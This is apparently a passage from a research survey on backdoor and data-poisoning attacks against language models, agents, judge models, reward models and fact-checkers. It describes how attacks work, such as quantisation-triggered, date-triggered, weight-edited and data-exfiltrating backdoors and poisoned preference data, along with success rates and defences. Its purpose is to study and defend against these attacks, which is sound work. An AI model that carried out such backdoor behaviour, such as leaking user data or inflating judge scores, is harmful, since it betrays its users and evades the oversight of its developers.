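| | After 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion weights | Before the attack | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| | After fine-tuning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| | After 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance. The table supports this for the smaller model but not for the larger one, whose SWE-bench score did not improve. Their conclusion about the larger model relies on scores that exclude runs that timed out. These scores are less relevant to a user, who would notice that the model had become slower. The smaller model's gain on TerminalBench-Lite is also partly due to this extra training, which the original model did not receive.

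The backdoor survived reinforcement learning, probably because the trigger did not appear in the practice tasks, so nothing discouraged the attacker's tool call. But the attacker ran this training, and it lasted at most 22 steps, so the result is weak evidence about whether a developer could remove the backdoor with much longer training on clean tasks.

The attack needed far more poison than the shopping attacks in the previous section. Syros and colleagues tried poisoned sets equal to 25% and 50% of the clean data. The ASR on tasks like those in training was at least 85.9% at both rates. On five unfamiliar code repositories, it ranged from 32.7% to 63.4% at the 25% rate and from 84.1% to 94.8% at the 50% rate. Testing only familiar tasks would have hidden most of the difference between the two rates.

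The poisoned examples also contained reasoning in which the model openly acknowledged the trigger and the attacker's action. Without that reasoning, the attack success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and 0.0% for the larger one. This form of the attack therefore depends on reasoning that a monitor could read.

A backdoor's success rate can vary with the harness the model runs in. The researchers recorded the poisoned trajectories in Anthropic's Claude Code, where later tests gave attack success rates of 97.0% for the smaller model and 91.0% for the larger one. The rates were 74.0% and 77.0% in Pi, an open harness, and 37.3% and 63.0% in OpenAI's Codex, where the model has to write the same command in a different form.

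An attacker can also make the harness part of the trigger. In another experiment, the backdoor worked only if the list of available tools included one found in Claude Code. With that tool, the ASR was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger one. It fell to zero for both when the researchers removed the tool or used Pi. A company that tests a model in one harness and uses it in another could miss such a backdoor.

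### When clean reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

Reinforcement learning left the backdoor in *Kerkoporta* almost unchanged, but it can also make a backdoor much stronger, as Zhang (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. In Zhang's experiment, the attacker first poisons the fine-tuning data so that the model learns to call a tool the attacker controls. The developer then trains the model by reinforcement learning with clean data and an untampered reward.

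The attacker's tool always returns the right answer, so calling it earns a higher reward than solving the problem unaided. Let $p$ be the probability that the model calls the tool, $r_o$ the average reward when it does and $r_m$ the average reward when it doesn't. The expected reward is

$$J(p)=p\,r_o+(1-p)\,r_m,\qquad \frac{dJ}{dp}=r_o-r_m$$

If the tool is always right and the model alone is right 40% of the time, the expected reward rises with $p$ at a slope of $1-0.4=0.6$, so training pushes the model towards the tool. For this to start, the model has to call the tool occasionally, because reinforcement learning can only reward actions that the model tries.

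Zhang tested Qwen3-8B, an open model, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, so a developer who checked the model only before reinforcement learning would have seen almost no sign of the backdoor. After reinforcement learning, the attack succeeded between 40% and 98% of the time on inputs like those in training and between 13% and 30% on others.

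Once the model relies on the tool, the tool's answers can change the model's behavior in other ways. Zhang reports that these answers could give a model lasting preferences, for example for a brand, which appeared later even when the model called no tools. Blocking the tool after training would therefore not undo the whole attack. When Zhang used language models to look for the attack, their precision was 4.5%, so more than 95% of their warnings were false.

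### Leaking data through tool calls

A fine-tuned agent can harm its user without running any unusual code. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack in which the attacker publishes a model as a specialist assistant for some profession. The trigger is a combination of one to five words that people in that profession often use.

Once active, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user, such as a name, location or earlier conversation. It then sends these details to the attacker's server in what looks like a normal search request. The user still receives a helpful answer, as in the thought attack from the previous section.

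The attacker's server can also compare the stolen details with a list of what the attacker wants and return search results that steer the conversation towards the missing ones. For instance, a user who never stored an address might mention one a few messages later. A backdoor that only sent out the existing memory could not obtain that address.

Zhang and Pei fine-tuned their models on 2,500 examples for each combination of trigger words, mixed with ordinary examples that lacked the combination. Requiring more trigger words makes accidental activation less likely, but fewer users will trigger the attack.

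The attack requires an agent that can read stored personal details and contact outside servers freely. Many people who run open models on their own computers give the models both abilities. Zhang and Pei acknowledge that hosted services with a strict list of permitted connections are less exposed. An operator could apply the same restriction to a downloaded model, which would block the leak even if the backdoor remained in the weights.

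### Editing the finished weights

An attacker can change a model's stored weights directly after training, as in the model-editing attacks described earlier. Microsoft researchers applied this to agents with a technique called Lazarus. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), changing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant a backdoor. The researchers chose neurons that are rarely active in normal use, which helps explain why the model's ordinary behaviour hardly changed.

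TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which researchers edited an 8-billion-parameter terminal agent and asked it to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a certain error message, the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script. This single demonstration shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

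The trigger can also be a date. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the researcher behind Lazarus, gives the example of an agent that changes its behaviour when 2027 begins. Many agents have the current date in their prompt or can look it up. Ordinary tests run before that day would miss the backdoor, however many tasks they covered, and afterwards every copy with access to the date could misbehave at once. A tester could look for such a trigger by setting the agent's clock forward, but would have to guess which dates to try.

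The attacker needs write access to the weight files, which could come from a stolen account or a compromised storage system. Both the developer's own models and models from strangers are therefore at risk.

The best check is to compare the files with the original weights. Normal fine-tuning makes small changes across much of the model, while an edit of this kind makes large changes in a few places. Microsoft also reports that AI agents could find the edits when asked to. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, a security officer at Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no detection or false-alarm rates. He adds that an auditor who can find experimental edits may still miss those of an attacker who planned for the audit.

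### Compression as the switch

Large models need a lot of memory, so people often compress them before running them on their own computers. Quantisation does this by storing each weight with fewer bits. A weight stored in four bits can take only 16 values, so the software rounds the original number to one of them, and many different original weights end up the same.

Suppose a model with three weights takes a harmful action when the trigger is present and the weights add up to more than 2.5. Compression rounds each weight to the nearest whole number.

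| Version of the model | Weights | Sum | Response to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | Normal |
| Compressed | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | Harmful |

Someone who tests the uncompressed model with the trigger will see normal behaviour, but rounding turns the same file into a harmful model.

To build such a model, the attacker first trains a harmful one with weights $\theta_h$. The attacker then looks for new weights $\theta_*$ that behave like the clean model's weights $\theta_0$ but still round to the same values as $\theta_h$. If $Q$ is the rounding step, the two conditions are

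$$f(x;\theta_*)\approx f(x;\theta_0)\quad\text{and}\quad Q(\theta_*)=Q(\theta_h)$$

The first condition has to hold for inputs with the trigger as well as without it.

Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that this works on models that write text, and Liu and Yan (2026) extended it to agents in *AGENTQ*. When they applied the earlier method directly, the attack survived compression, but the compressed model could no longer write valid tool calls. This makes the agent useless to its owner and causes the attacker's calls to fail too. Liu and Yan avoided the problem by changing only part of the network.

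They tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights each and three common compression formats. The attacker wanted the agent to choose a particular tool, add certain text to a tool call or insert an advertisement. Without compression, the attack never succeeded on test inputs that contained the trigger. With compression, the attack success rate was between 76% and 100%, and above 94% in most cases.

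These ASRs are for the compression format that worked best for each model and goal. The user chooses the format, so an attacker could not count on the best one. Liu and Yan also ran the same 9-billion-weight file on two servers, one with no compression and one that compressed it to four bits. The uncompressed agent behaved normally, while the compressed one carried out the attack every time.

Safety testing the published file is therefore not enough if users run a compressed version. Testers can compress the model before testing it, but they still have to find the trigger.

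### Scanning a downloaded model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't tell at which stage an attacker might have interfered. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that searches for triggers even when the backdoor's behavior is unknown.

Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), it extracts memorised text from the model and picks out suspicious fragments. It then ranks them by their effects inside the model, such as whether a fragment draws unusual attention and makes the output less random.

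The scanner needs the weight files, so it can't examine a commercial model available only over the internet. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. A backdoor planted by editing neurons directly poses a different problem, because the model has no poisoned examples to memorise.

### Laboratory demonstrations and real incidents

Researchers planted all the backdoors described in this section. Syros and colleagues ran their compromised agents in isolated environments and did not release the models. Microsoft told Help Net Security that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus. Kirkwood thinks preparation is sensible but says that calling such a model a "sleeper agent" "gets ahead of the evidence".

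Attackers have targeted the software around AI models. On 17 November 2026, they published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, an agent-building package downloaded almost 200,000 times a month. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that the package still worked normally while the added code stole passwords and access keys. The malicious versions were online for less than an hour. The attack used ordinary malware and did not depend on a language model's behaviour.

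A worm called Miasma, which spread through dozens of Microsoft's code repositories in June 2026, was more like the repository attacks described earlier. It targeted people who used AI coding tools, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*. The attackers planted code in the repositories and did not alter any model's weights.

News reports can blur this distinction because security specialists also use "backdoor" for any program that gives an attacker secret access to a computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor* (2025) describes malware that received commands through an OpenAI service. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had used its models, so the service acted only as a message channel.

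These incidents are still relevant to the risk from backdoored models. Attackers who can replace a popular package or change a company's repositories may also be able to reach stored model weights, which is the access Lazarus requires.

None of these incidents involved a backdoored model, but that is only weak evidence that attackers have never used one. Banerjee, who writes about attacks on the integrity of AI systems, points out that victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to. There would also be no incident to report if a backdoor's trigger had not yet appeared.

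## Can models that check other models' work be backdoored?

Verification is any task whose output is a judgment about something else. Judge models score or compare answers, and reward models score answers during training. Fact-checkers assess whether claims are true, safety filters classify messages as harmful or harmless, and code reviewers accept or reject programs.

Verification resembles classification in form, because a verdict is usually a label, a score or a choice between two answers. But the verifier's input often comes from the people whose work it checks, and they want a good verdict. For example, a company that enters its own model in a contest can put a trigger in every answer the model gives.

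### How a wrong verdict spreads

A judge model's wrong verdict often affects other systems, whereas the harm from a classifier mislabeling a film review may go no further. Companies choose models by their leaderboard rank, and some leaderboards rely on judge models. Developers also use judges to select training examples, so text with an undeserved high score can enter the next model's data. Reward models have an even more direct effect, because developers train other models to score well on them.

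*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which Ding and colleagues changed only the rubric, the written criteria that a judge applies. The judge still did well on standard benchmarks, but its accuracy on harmlessness fell by up to 27.9% in the area the attackers had chosen. A model trained on the biased judge's preferences then acquired the same bias.

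### BadJudge

*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang et al., 2025) plants backdoors in judge models. The attacker trains a candidate model to put the trigger in every answer and poisons the judge so that it gives those answers the top score. The paper considers attackers with three levels of access to the judge's training.

| Access | Example of an attacker | What the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Someone who publishes web pages that a developer may collect | The text |
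| Partial | A dishonest annotator | The text and its score |
| Full | Someone who publishes a finished judge | The text, its score and which examples to poison |

The first two are data poisoning and the third is model poisoning.

In the main experiment, the judge was a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on 100,000 evaluations with scores from 1 to 5. The researchers poisoned 10% of the data and had the judge score a candidate's answers to 80 prompts. The table shows the candidate's average score before and after the attack.

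| Access | Rare word as trigger | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Partial | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Full | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

The abstract reports that web poisoning, the minimal level, inflated scores by 20%. This matches the rise of about one point out of five when the trigger was a rare word, but the other two triggers slightly lowered the score. At this level the attacker can't change any scores, so the researchers added the trigger only to responses that already had the top score, much as in a clean-label attack. Only about a fifth of the responses had that score, so this test may also have used fewer poisoned examples than the others.

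With full access, the researchers poisoned only examples that had scored below 5, the top score, and changed their scores to 5. The trigger was then the only feature that could explain the new score, so training strongly pushed the judge to rely on it.

The best-known result is that poisoning 1% of the judge's data tripled the candidate's score. The score rose from 1.4 to 4.6 when the attacker had full access and used a rare word as the trigger. An appendix instead gives 2.03 and 4.54, a little more than double. Either way, a poor candidate received a nearly perfect score. Because the attacker had full access, the result doesn't show what an annotator could achieve by poisoning 1% of the data.

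Tong and colleagues measured clean performance by how often the judge gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o mini. Agreement was 42.5% before the attack and 45.0% after the strongest rare-word attack. At a poisoning rate of 1%, however, agreement fell from 45.0% to 22.5%, according to the appendix, which a developer might notice.

The attack worked in fewer settings against judges that choose between two answers. With a rare word as the trigger and full access, the candidate's win rate against a Gemma model rose from 22.5% to 95.0%. With partial access, the rate fell from 27.5% to 25.0%, and the style and sentence-structure triggers lowered it even with full access. Tong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could corrupt a judge trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, by poisoning 2,400 questions and 900 votes, or 1% of the data. But a voter has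 at most an annotator's access, which gave attackers no advantage in these tests.

The researchers also attacked two other kinds of verifier by poisoning 10% of their training data. A backdoored safety filter passed 82.9% of harmful prompts that contained the trigger, compared with 45.0% for the unaltered filter. A backdoored reranker, which reorders search results, put the poisoned document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, compared with 0.7% without the attack. In a RAG system, such a reranker could move a planted text to the top of the results, where the model is more likely to read it.

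### An inflated leaderboard

Suppose a judge scores five models, and Model E belongs to the attacker. The table uses a one-point rise for web poisoning and the 4.6 score from the 1% experiment.

| Model | Honest score | Honest rank | Score with web poisoning | Rank | Score with full access | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 1 | 4.2 | 1 | 4.2 | 2 |
| B | 3.8 | 2 | 3.8 | 3 | 3.8 | 3 |
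| C | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| D | 3.2 | 4 | 3.2 | 5 | 3.2 | 5 |
| E | 3.0 | 5 | 4.0 | 2 | 4.6 | 1 |

Model E rises from last place to second or first without improving. The other four scores are still correct, so checking them would not reveal the problem. People or an independent judge would have to rescore Model E's answers. In the *BadJudge* experiments, GPT-4o mini gave the candidate's triggered answers about 1.6 out of 5.

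### Model merging

Judges often explain their scores, so one possible defence is to look for explanations that don't fit. Tong and colleagues had a larger model do this. It flagged 26% of the cases with a rare-word trigger and 78% of the cases without one, so it was worse than guessing.

Model merging worked better. It averages the weights of two models that developers have fine-tuned from the same original:

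$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

Here $\theta_A$ was a judge that scores answers and $\theta_B$ was a judge that chooses between them. Developers already merge such judges to get one model that does both jobs, so the defence takes little extra work. The table shows how often an attacker using a rare-word trigger got the top score or won the comparison.

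| Judge | Access | No attack | Poisoned | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives scores | Minimal | 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| | Partial | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| | Full | 0% | 93.8% | 0% |
| Chooses between answers | Minimal | 18.8% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| | Partial | 27.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| | Full | 22.5% | 95.0% | 58.8% |

The abstract's claim that merging reduces the attack success rate to nearly 0% is true only of the judge that gives scores. When the merged model chose between answers, the attacker with full access still won 58.8% of the time, and the attacker with minimal access won more often than before merging.

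Tong and colleagues explain the effect as dilution. If only one of the two models has a backdoor, averaging their weights halves the change that created it. In this test both models had backdoors, so dilution by a clean model can't explain the effect. The two backdoors led to different outputs, a number and a letter, and may have interfered with each other. *BadMerging*, the paper they cite for the dilution effect, is about backdoor attacks on merged models, so developers can't assume that merging will stop an attacker who expects it.

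Further training on clean data also helped, cutting the rate of top scores from 93.8% to 6.3% for the attacker with full access. But the average score was still 2.79, compared with 1.62 after merging, and this method requires data that the developer can trust.

### Poisoned preferences

Suppose an annotator has marked answer $y^+$ to a prompt $x$ as better than answer $y^-$. If $r(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives, its training loss is

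$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. An attacker who swaps the two answers reverses what the model learns from that pair.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests containing a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as better, so that the final chatbot will comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger. They simulated the attack by altering part of a public dataset of about 42,500 preference pairs.

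Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, or 212, reduced the reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs from 73.3% to 42.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed above 74%. But backdooring the chatbots trained with such reward models was harder. For chatbots with 7 or 13 billion weights, it required a poisoning rate of 5%, or 3% if the reinforcement learning went through the data twice or the attacker wanted compliance on only one topic.

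*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack meant to make a model mention a chosen company or group in a positive or negative way. The paper reported success in some cases when poisoned pairs made up only 1% of the preference data. Like the brand-mention attack by Shu and colleagues, this attack has no trigger, so it plants no backdoor.

| | Rando and Tramèr | Baumgärtner and colleagues |
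|---|---|---|
| Goal | Compliance with any harmful request | Favourable or unfavourable mentions |
| Trigger | A string in the prompt | None |
| Poisoned preference pairs | About 2,100 (5%) | 3,500 (1%) or 2,000 (4.6%), depending on the dataset |
| Poison in the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Yes, though they report that the attack works without it | 5.1% or 2.3% of examples |
| Reinforcement learning | One pass with PPO, a standard algorithm | Three rounds of best-of-N |

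The 1% is of a much larger dataset, so it amounts to more poisoned pairs than Rando and Tramèr's 5%. In that experiment the attacker had also poisoned 5.1% of the examples that the language model learned to imitate. The goals also differ, because a good answer can mention a soft drink, so the attacker's examples barely conflict with the clean ones, whereas examples of complying with harmful requests contradict the rest of the harmlessness data.

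In best-of-N training, the model writes $N$ answers to each prompt, here 32, and then learns to imitate the one with the highest reward. This can quickly strengthen a rare behaviour. If each answer mentions the company with probability $p$, and the reward model always ranks such answers first, the chosen answer mentions it with probability $1-(1-p)^{32}$, which is about 82% for $p=5.3\%$. In the experiments, every attack succeeded if the model's rate of suitable mentions was above 5.3% before this training.

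The attack worked for 18 of the 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. It counted as successful if mentions of the target with the intended sentiment trended upward and appeared in at least 10% of answers. Positive mentions were much easier to produce than negative ones. On one dataset, they appeared in at least 95% of answers for all six targets after three rounds.

### Why a corrupted reward model may not corrupt the chatbot

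A reward model only scores the chatbot's answers, so, as with the tool calls described earlier, reinforcement learning can't reward behaviour that the chatbot never produces. The trigger also has to appear in the prompts used for this training. Rando and Tramèr assume that developers reuse the annotators' prompts. If a developer wrote new ones, the trigger would probably never appear in training, and the chatbot wouldn't learn the harmful response.

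The size of the reward matters as well. PPO training usually includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the model's original behaviour $\pi_0$. If training reaches the best balance between reward and penalty, the odds of a harmful answer $h$ against a safe answer $s$ are

$$\frac{\pi(h\mid x)}{\pi(s\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(h\mid x)}{\pi_0(s\mid x)}\cdot\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,h)-r(x,s)}{\beta}\Big)$$

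Suppose the original model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time and otherwise gives the safe one. If the harmful answer's reward is higher by $2\beta$, its probability rises to only about 7%, but if the gap is $6\beta$, it rises to about 80%. The reward model's accuracy is the same in both cases because it ranks the two answers wrongly each time. Rando and Tramèr found that a higher poisoning rate made the reward model more confident in its wrong rankings, which helps to explain why the chatbot needed more poison.

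This protection is limited. Once the poisoning rate was high enough, reinforcement learning spread the backdoor to topics the attacker had not covered, while imitation training on the same data did not.

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested an attack that poisons only the language model. They had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned model's answers, and it seldom chose one with the mention the attacker wanted until most of the answers contained it. They therefore recommend using separate data sources for the two models.

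Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that backdoors required about 4% to 5% poisoned data with both DPO and PPO when the attacker chose the pairs at random. An attacker who selected the most influential pairs needed 0.5% with DPO, but similar selection did not help against PPO. The paper suggests that PPO's two stages may provide the protection. Making the model generally harmful, without a trigger, could take as much as 25% poisoned data.

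In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained with DPO learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote for new prompts.

An annotator may be able to change only the rankings, not the text. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reversed 5% of the rankings to make a model write longer answers, which cost more to produce. Its answers were longer than a clean model's in 73.1% of comparisons, or 57.1% when the researchers chose at random which rankings to reverse. In a backdoor version of the attack, the answers were longer for 70.2% of questions that began with a certain common word and 54.4% of other questions.

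A model can be backdoored even if the verifier used to train it is sound. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes an attack on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics. The attacker planted a backdoor by poisoning less than 2% of the training data, without changing the verifier.

### Poisoned evidence and poisoned fact-checkers

An automated fact-checker retrieves evidence about a claim and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes it. An attacker can plant false evidence, as in PoisonedRAG, or corrupt the model that reads the evidence. A corrupted model may give wrong verdicts even when the evidence is genuine.

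Most of the research concerns manipulated evidence, and much of it uses FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022) reports that adding machine-written articles about the claims reduced performance by about 40%. Adding ordinary news articles on the same topics reduced it by about 3%, so the loss came mainly from text aimed at particular claims. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) classifies ways of manipulating evidence and tests them with attackers who know different amounts about the system.

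Newer fact-checkers are agents that divide a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each, which gives some protection against planted text. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple advert. A planted text that confirms the letter doesn't answer who first published it, and genuine evidence on that question leads to a satirical website.

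*Fact2Fiction* overcomes this by planting evidence for each of the smaller questions. It also uses the explanations that fact-checkers publish with their verdicts, because these show which evidence mattered most. Its success rates were 8.9% to 21.2% higher than PoisonedRAG's, and it needed 6.3% to 12.5% as much planted text for a similar effect. Using the explanations raised its success rate by up to 12.4% when the attacker could plant little text. Fact-checkers could withhold the explanations, but readers need them to check the reasoning.

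False evidence in the training data can also corrupt the model. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, planted false evidence only in the collection used for training and tested the fact-checker on clean evidence. During training, the model might see a true claim labelled "true" alongside evidence against it, and so learn less about how evidence relates to verdicts.

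In one dataset, which has six possible verdicts, the planted sentences made up 7.4% of the collection and up to 35.2% of the evidence that the system retrieved in training. The model's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell by as much as 46.9%, from 0.280 to 0.148. On another dataset, with three possible verdicts and 3.1% planted sentences, F1 fell by at most 15.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

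This attack plants no backdoor either. It makes the model worse in general, so ordinary testing could reveal the problem. None of these studies tested a backdoored fact-checker, such as one that gives wrong verdicts only on claims about a certain company.

### Safety filters, code reviewers and proof checkers

Al Masoud and colleagues examined 863 works on the security of judge models and selected 45 for detailed review. Their table lists nine attacks. One is the attack on robots described earlier, in which a judge helps to write the poisoned examples, and the other eight target judges. Of those eight, only *BadJudge* is a backdoor. Ding and colleagues' attack changes the rubric, and the other six change what the judge reads.

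Some of those six show how badly an unaltered verifier can fail. In the "master-key" attack by Zhao and colleagues (2025), verifiers accepted answers with almost no content in up to 80% of cases. Wei and colleagues reduced one safety filter's detection rate from 71.9% to 3.5% by changing the text it read.

The survey covers code review mainly as a task that judges perform. In its table of attacks, code review appears only as one of four tasks in Maloyan and colleagues' study of prompt injection. The table includes no backdoored code reviewer or proof checker, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the survey's search used the phrase "LLM-as-a-Judge" and few preprints were accepted. The table also omits Rando and Tramèr's attack on reward models.

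A backdoored code reviewer seems feasible, because its verdicts would be much like those of the safety filter in *BadJudge*. It could also make a backdoored code generator more dangerous by approving the flaws that the generator adds. A language model that grades mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose could also be poisoned, unlike formal proof checkers such as Lean, which are ordinary programs that follow fixed rules and have no trained weights.

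## Which datasets and benchmarks test attacks made at inference time?

Researchers test inference-time attacks by changing what the model reads and checking what it then does. They use ordinary task datasets with triggers added, collections of harmful requests, and benchmarks built specifically to test attacks.

### Three kinds of resource

ICLAttack and the studies of instruction backdoors added triggers to classification datasets such as SST-2 (film reviews) and AG News (news articles). BadChain used maths and commonsense questions, and PoisonedRAG used question-answering datasets. Each item has a known correct answer, so researchers can run the same items with the trigger to measure the attack success rate (ASR) and without it to measure clean performance. But mislabelling a film review is harmless, so these datasets can't show whether a model would do something dangerous. Most have also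 been public for years, and a model that saw the answers in training will score higher than it should.

AdvBench and similar collections contain harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They suit triggers meant to make a model comply. The requests have no correct answer, so a person or a judge model has to assess each response, and the researcher needs a second dataset to measure clean performance. Some collections are very small. TDC 2023 has 50 instructions, so if an attack succeeds on 40 of them, the measured ASR is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 69% to 91%. With 500 requests at the same ASR, the range would be 76% to 84%.

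Benchmarks built for attacks supply both the victim's task and the attack. They often include tools that an agent can call, so they can test for harmful actions. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers attacks on several parts of an agent. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests poisoned tool descriptions, and AgentDojo (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tests prompt injection. TrojanBench (Yang and colleagues) consists of poisoned code repositories. These benchmarks fix the attacker's access and the wording of the attack, so a low attack success rate may only mean that those particular attacks were weak.

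Zhou and colleagues list ten datasets often used to evaluate backdoors. Four are plain classification sets, and none is a document store or a set of agent tasks. Some of the listed sizes need correcting. They list 1.5 million for UltraChat-200k, a set of dialogues, but that figure fits the larger collection it came from. They list 20,000 for AlpacaEval, which is the number of human ratings, while the test itself has 805 instructions. The size of SST-2 depends on the version. They list 12,000, roughly the number of sentences in its parent collection, but a widely used version has about 70,000 entries because it includes phrases.

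The table gives the size of each whole collection. Most studies test only a sample.

| Name | Task | Size | Attack channel | Success test | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film-review sentiment | About 12,000 sentences | Instructions or examples in the prompt | The label matches | Public |
| AG News | News topics | 128,000 articles | Instructions or examples in the prompt | The label matches | Public |
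| GSM8K, MATH, ASDiv | Maths | About 8,500, 12,500 and 2,300 problems | Worked examples (BadChain) | The extra step or the attacker's exact answer appears | Public |
| CSQA, StrategyQA | Commonsense questions | About 12,200 and 2,800 questions | Worked examples (BadChain) | As above | Public |
| Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO | Question answering | 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts | Planted documents (PoisonedRAG) | The response contains the false answer | Public |
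| AgentPoison's tasks | Driving, question answering, health records | About 23,000, 10,000 and 700 stored entries | Planted memories | The attacker's action or its final effect occurs | Public |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 500 requests | A trigger in the prompt | The model complies | Public |
| TDC 2023 | Harmful requests | 50 instructions | A trigger in the prompt | The model complies | Public |
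| Agent Security Bench | Ten simulated agents | 50 ordinary and 400 attack tasks | Request, tool result, memory or system prompt | The agent uses the attacker's tool | Public |
| MCPTox | Tool use | 1,348 cases | Tool descriptions | The agent misuses a legitimate tool | Public |
| AgentDojo | Email, banking, travel and similar work | 97 tasks, 629 attack cases | Tool results | The agent achieves the attacker's goal | Public |
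| TrojanBench | Software development | 384 repositories | Code in the repository | The hidden code has its intended effect | Checking tools only; poisoned repositories withheld |
| BackdoorLLM | Text generation and reasoning | Four families of attack | Mostly training; worked examples for BadChain | Depends on the attack | Public |

Zhou and colleagues write that inference-phase attacks on retrieval-augmented generation lack large evaluation datasets. The document stores are already large, but there are too few target questions paired with believable false answers, which somebody has to write and check. PoisonedRAG attacked only 100 questions from each dataset.

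### Agent Security Bench

Agent Security Bench simulates ten agents with different jobs, such as system administrator and e-commerce manager. Its "over 400 tools" consist of 400 attack tools and 20 ordinary ones. The paper's abstract gives 27 attack and defence methods and seven metrics, but a table in the same paper lists 23 methods and eight metrics.

In every test, the attacker has already added a malicious tool to the agent's toolkit and tries to make the agent use it. The attacker can't see inside the model. The tests differ in where the attacker puts the text that recommends the tool. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over 13 models and the rates for two of them.

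| Attack | Where the attacker's text goes | Average | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user's request | 72.7% | 60.4% | 90.8% |
| Indirect prompt injection | A tool's result | 27.6% | 62.5% | 59.7% |
| Memory poisoning | Stored plans | 7.9% | 10.0% | 19.8% |
| Plan-of-Thought backdoor | Sample plans in the system prompt | 42.1% | 100% | 17.5% |
| Mixed attack | Request, tool result and memory | 84.3% | 89.3% | 94.5% |

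The benchmark's headline success rate of 84.3% is for the mixed attack, in which the attacker controls three channels at once. Direct injection through the user's request probably accounts for most of that success, since it reached 72.7% on its own.

The Plan-of-Thought backdoor is the only attack in the benchmark with a trigger, and the only one with a test of normal behaviour. That test keeps the altered plans in the system prompt but leaves the trigger out of the request. The other results measure prompt injection and memory poisoning in general, and don't show whether an attack could stay hidden until a chosen moment.

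Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable because they follow the attacker's instructions better, but that they also refuse more often, which can reverse the trend. Under direct injection, GPT-4o refused 20.1% of tasks and had a lower attack success rate than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which refused 3.0%. The Plan-of-Thought results don't follow a simple trend with capability either. The backdoor succeeded every time on GPT-4o but only 17.5% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also one of the strongest models tested.

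The refusal rates are uncertain because the benchmark has each model judge whether its own agent refused. A difference between two models may therefore reflect how they judge refusals as well as how often their agents refuse.

### MCPTox

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools. A program called an MCP server offers the tools. When an agent connects to the server, it loads each tool's name and description into its context before the user asks for anything.

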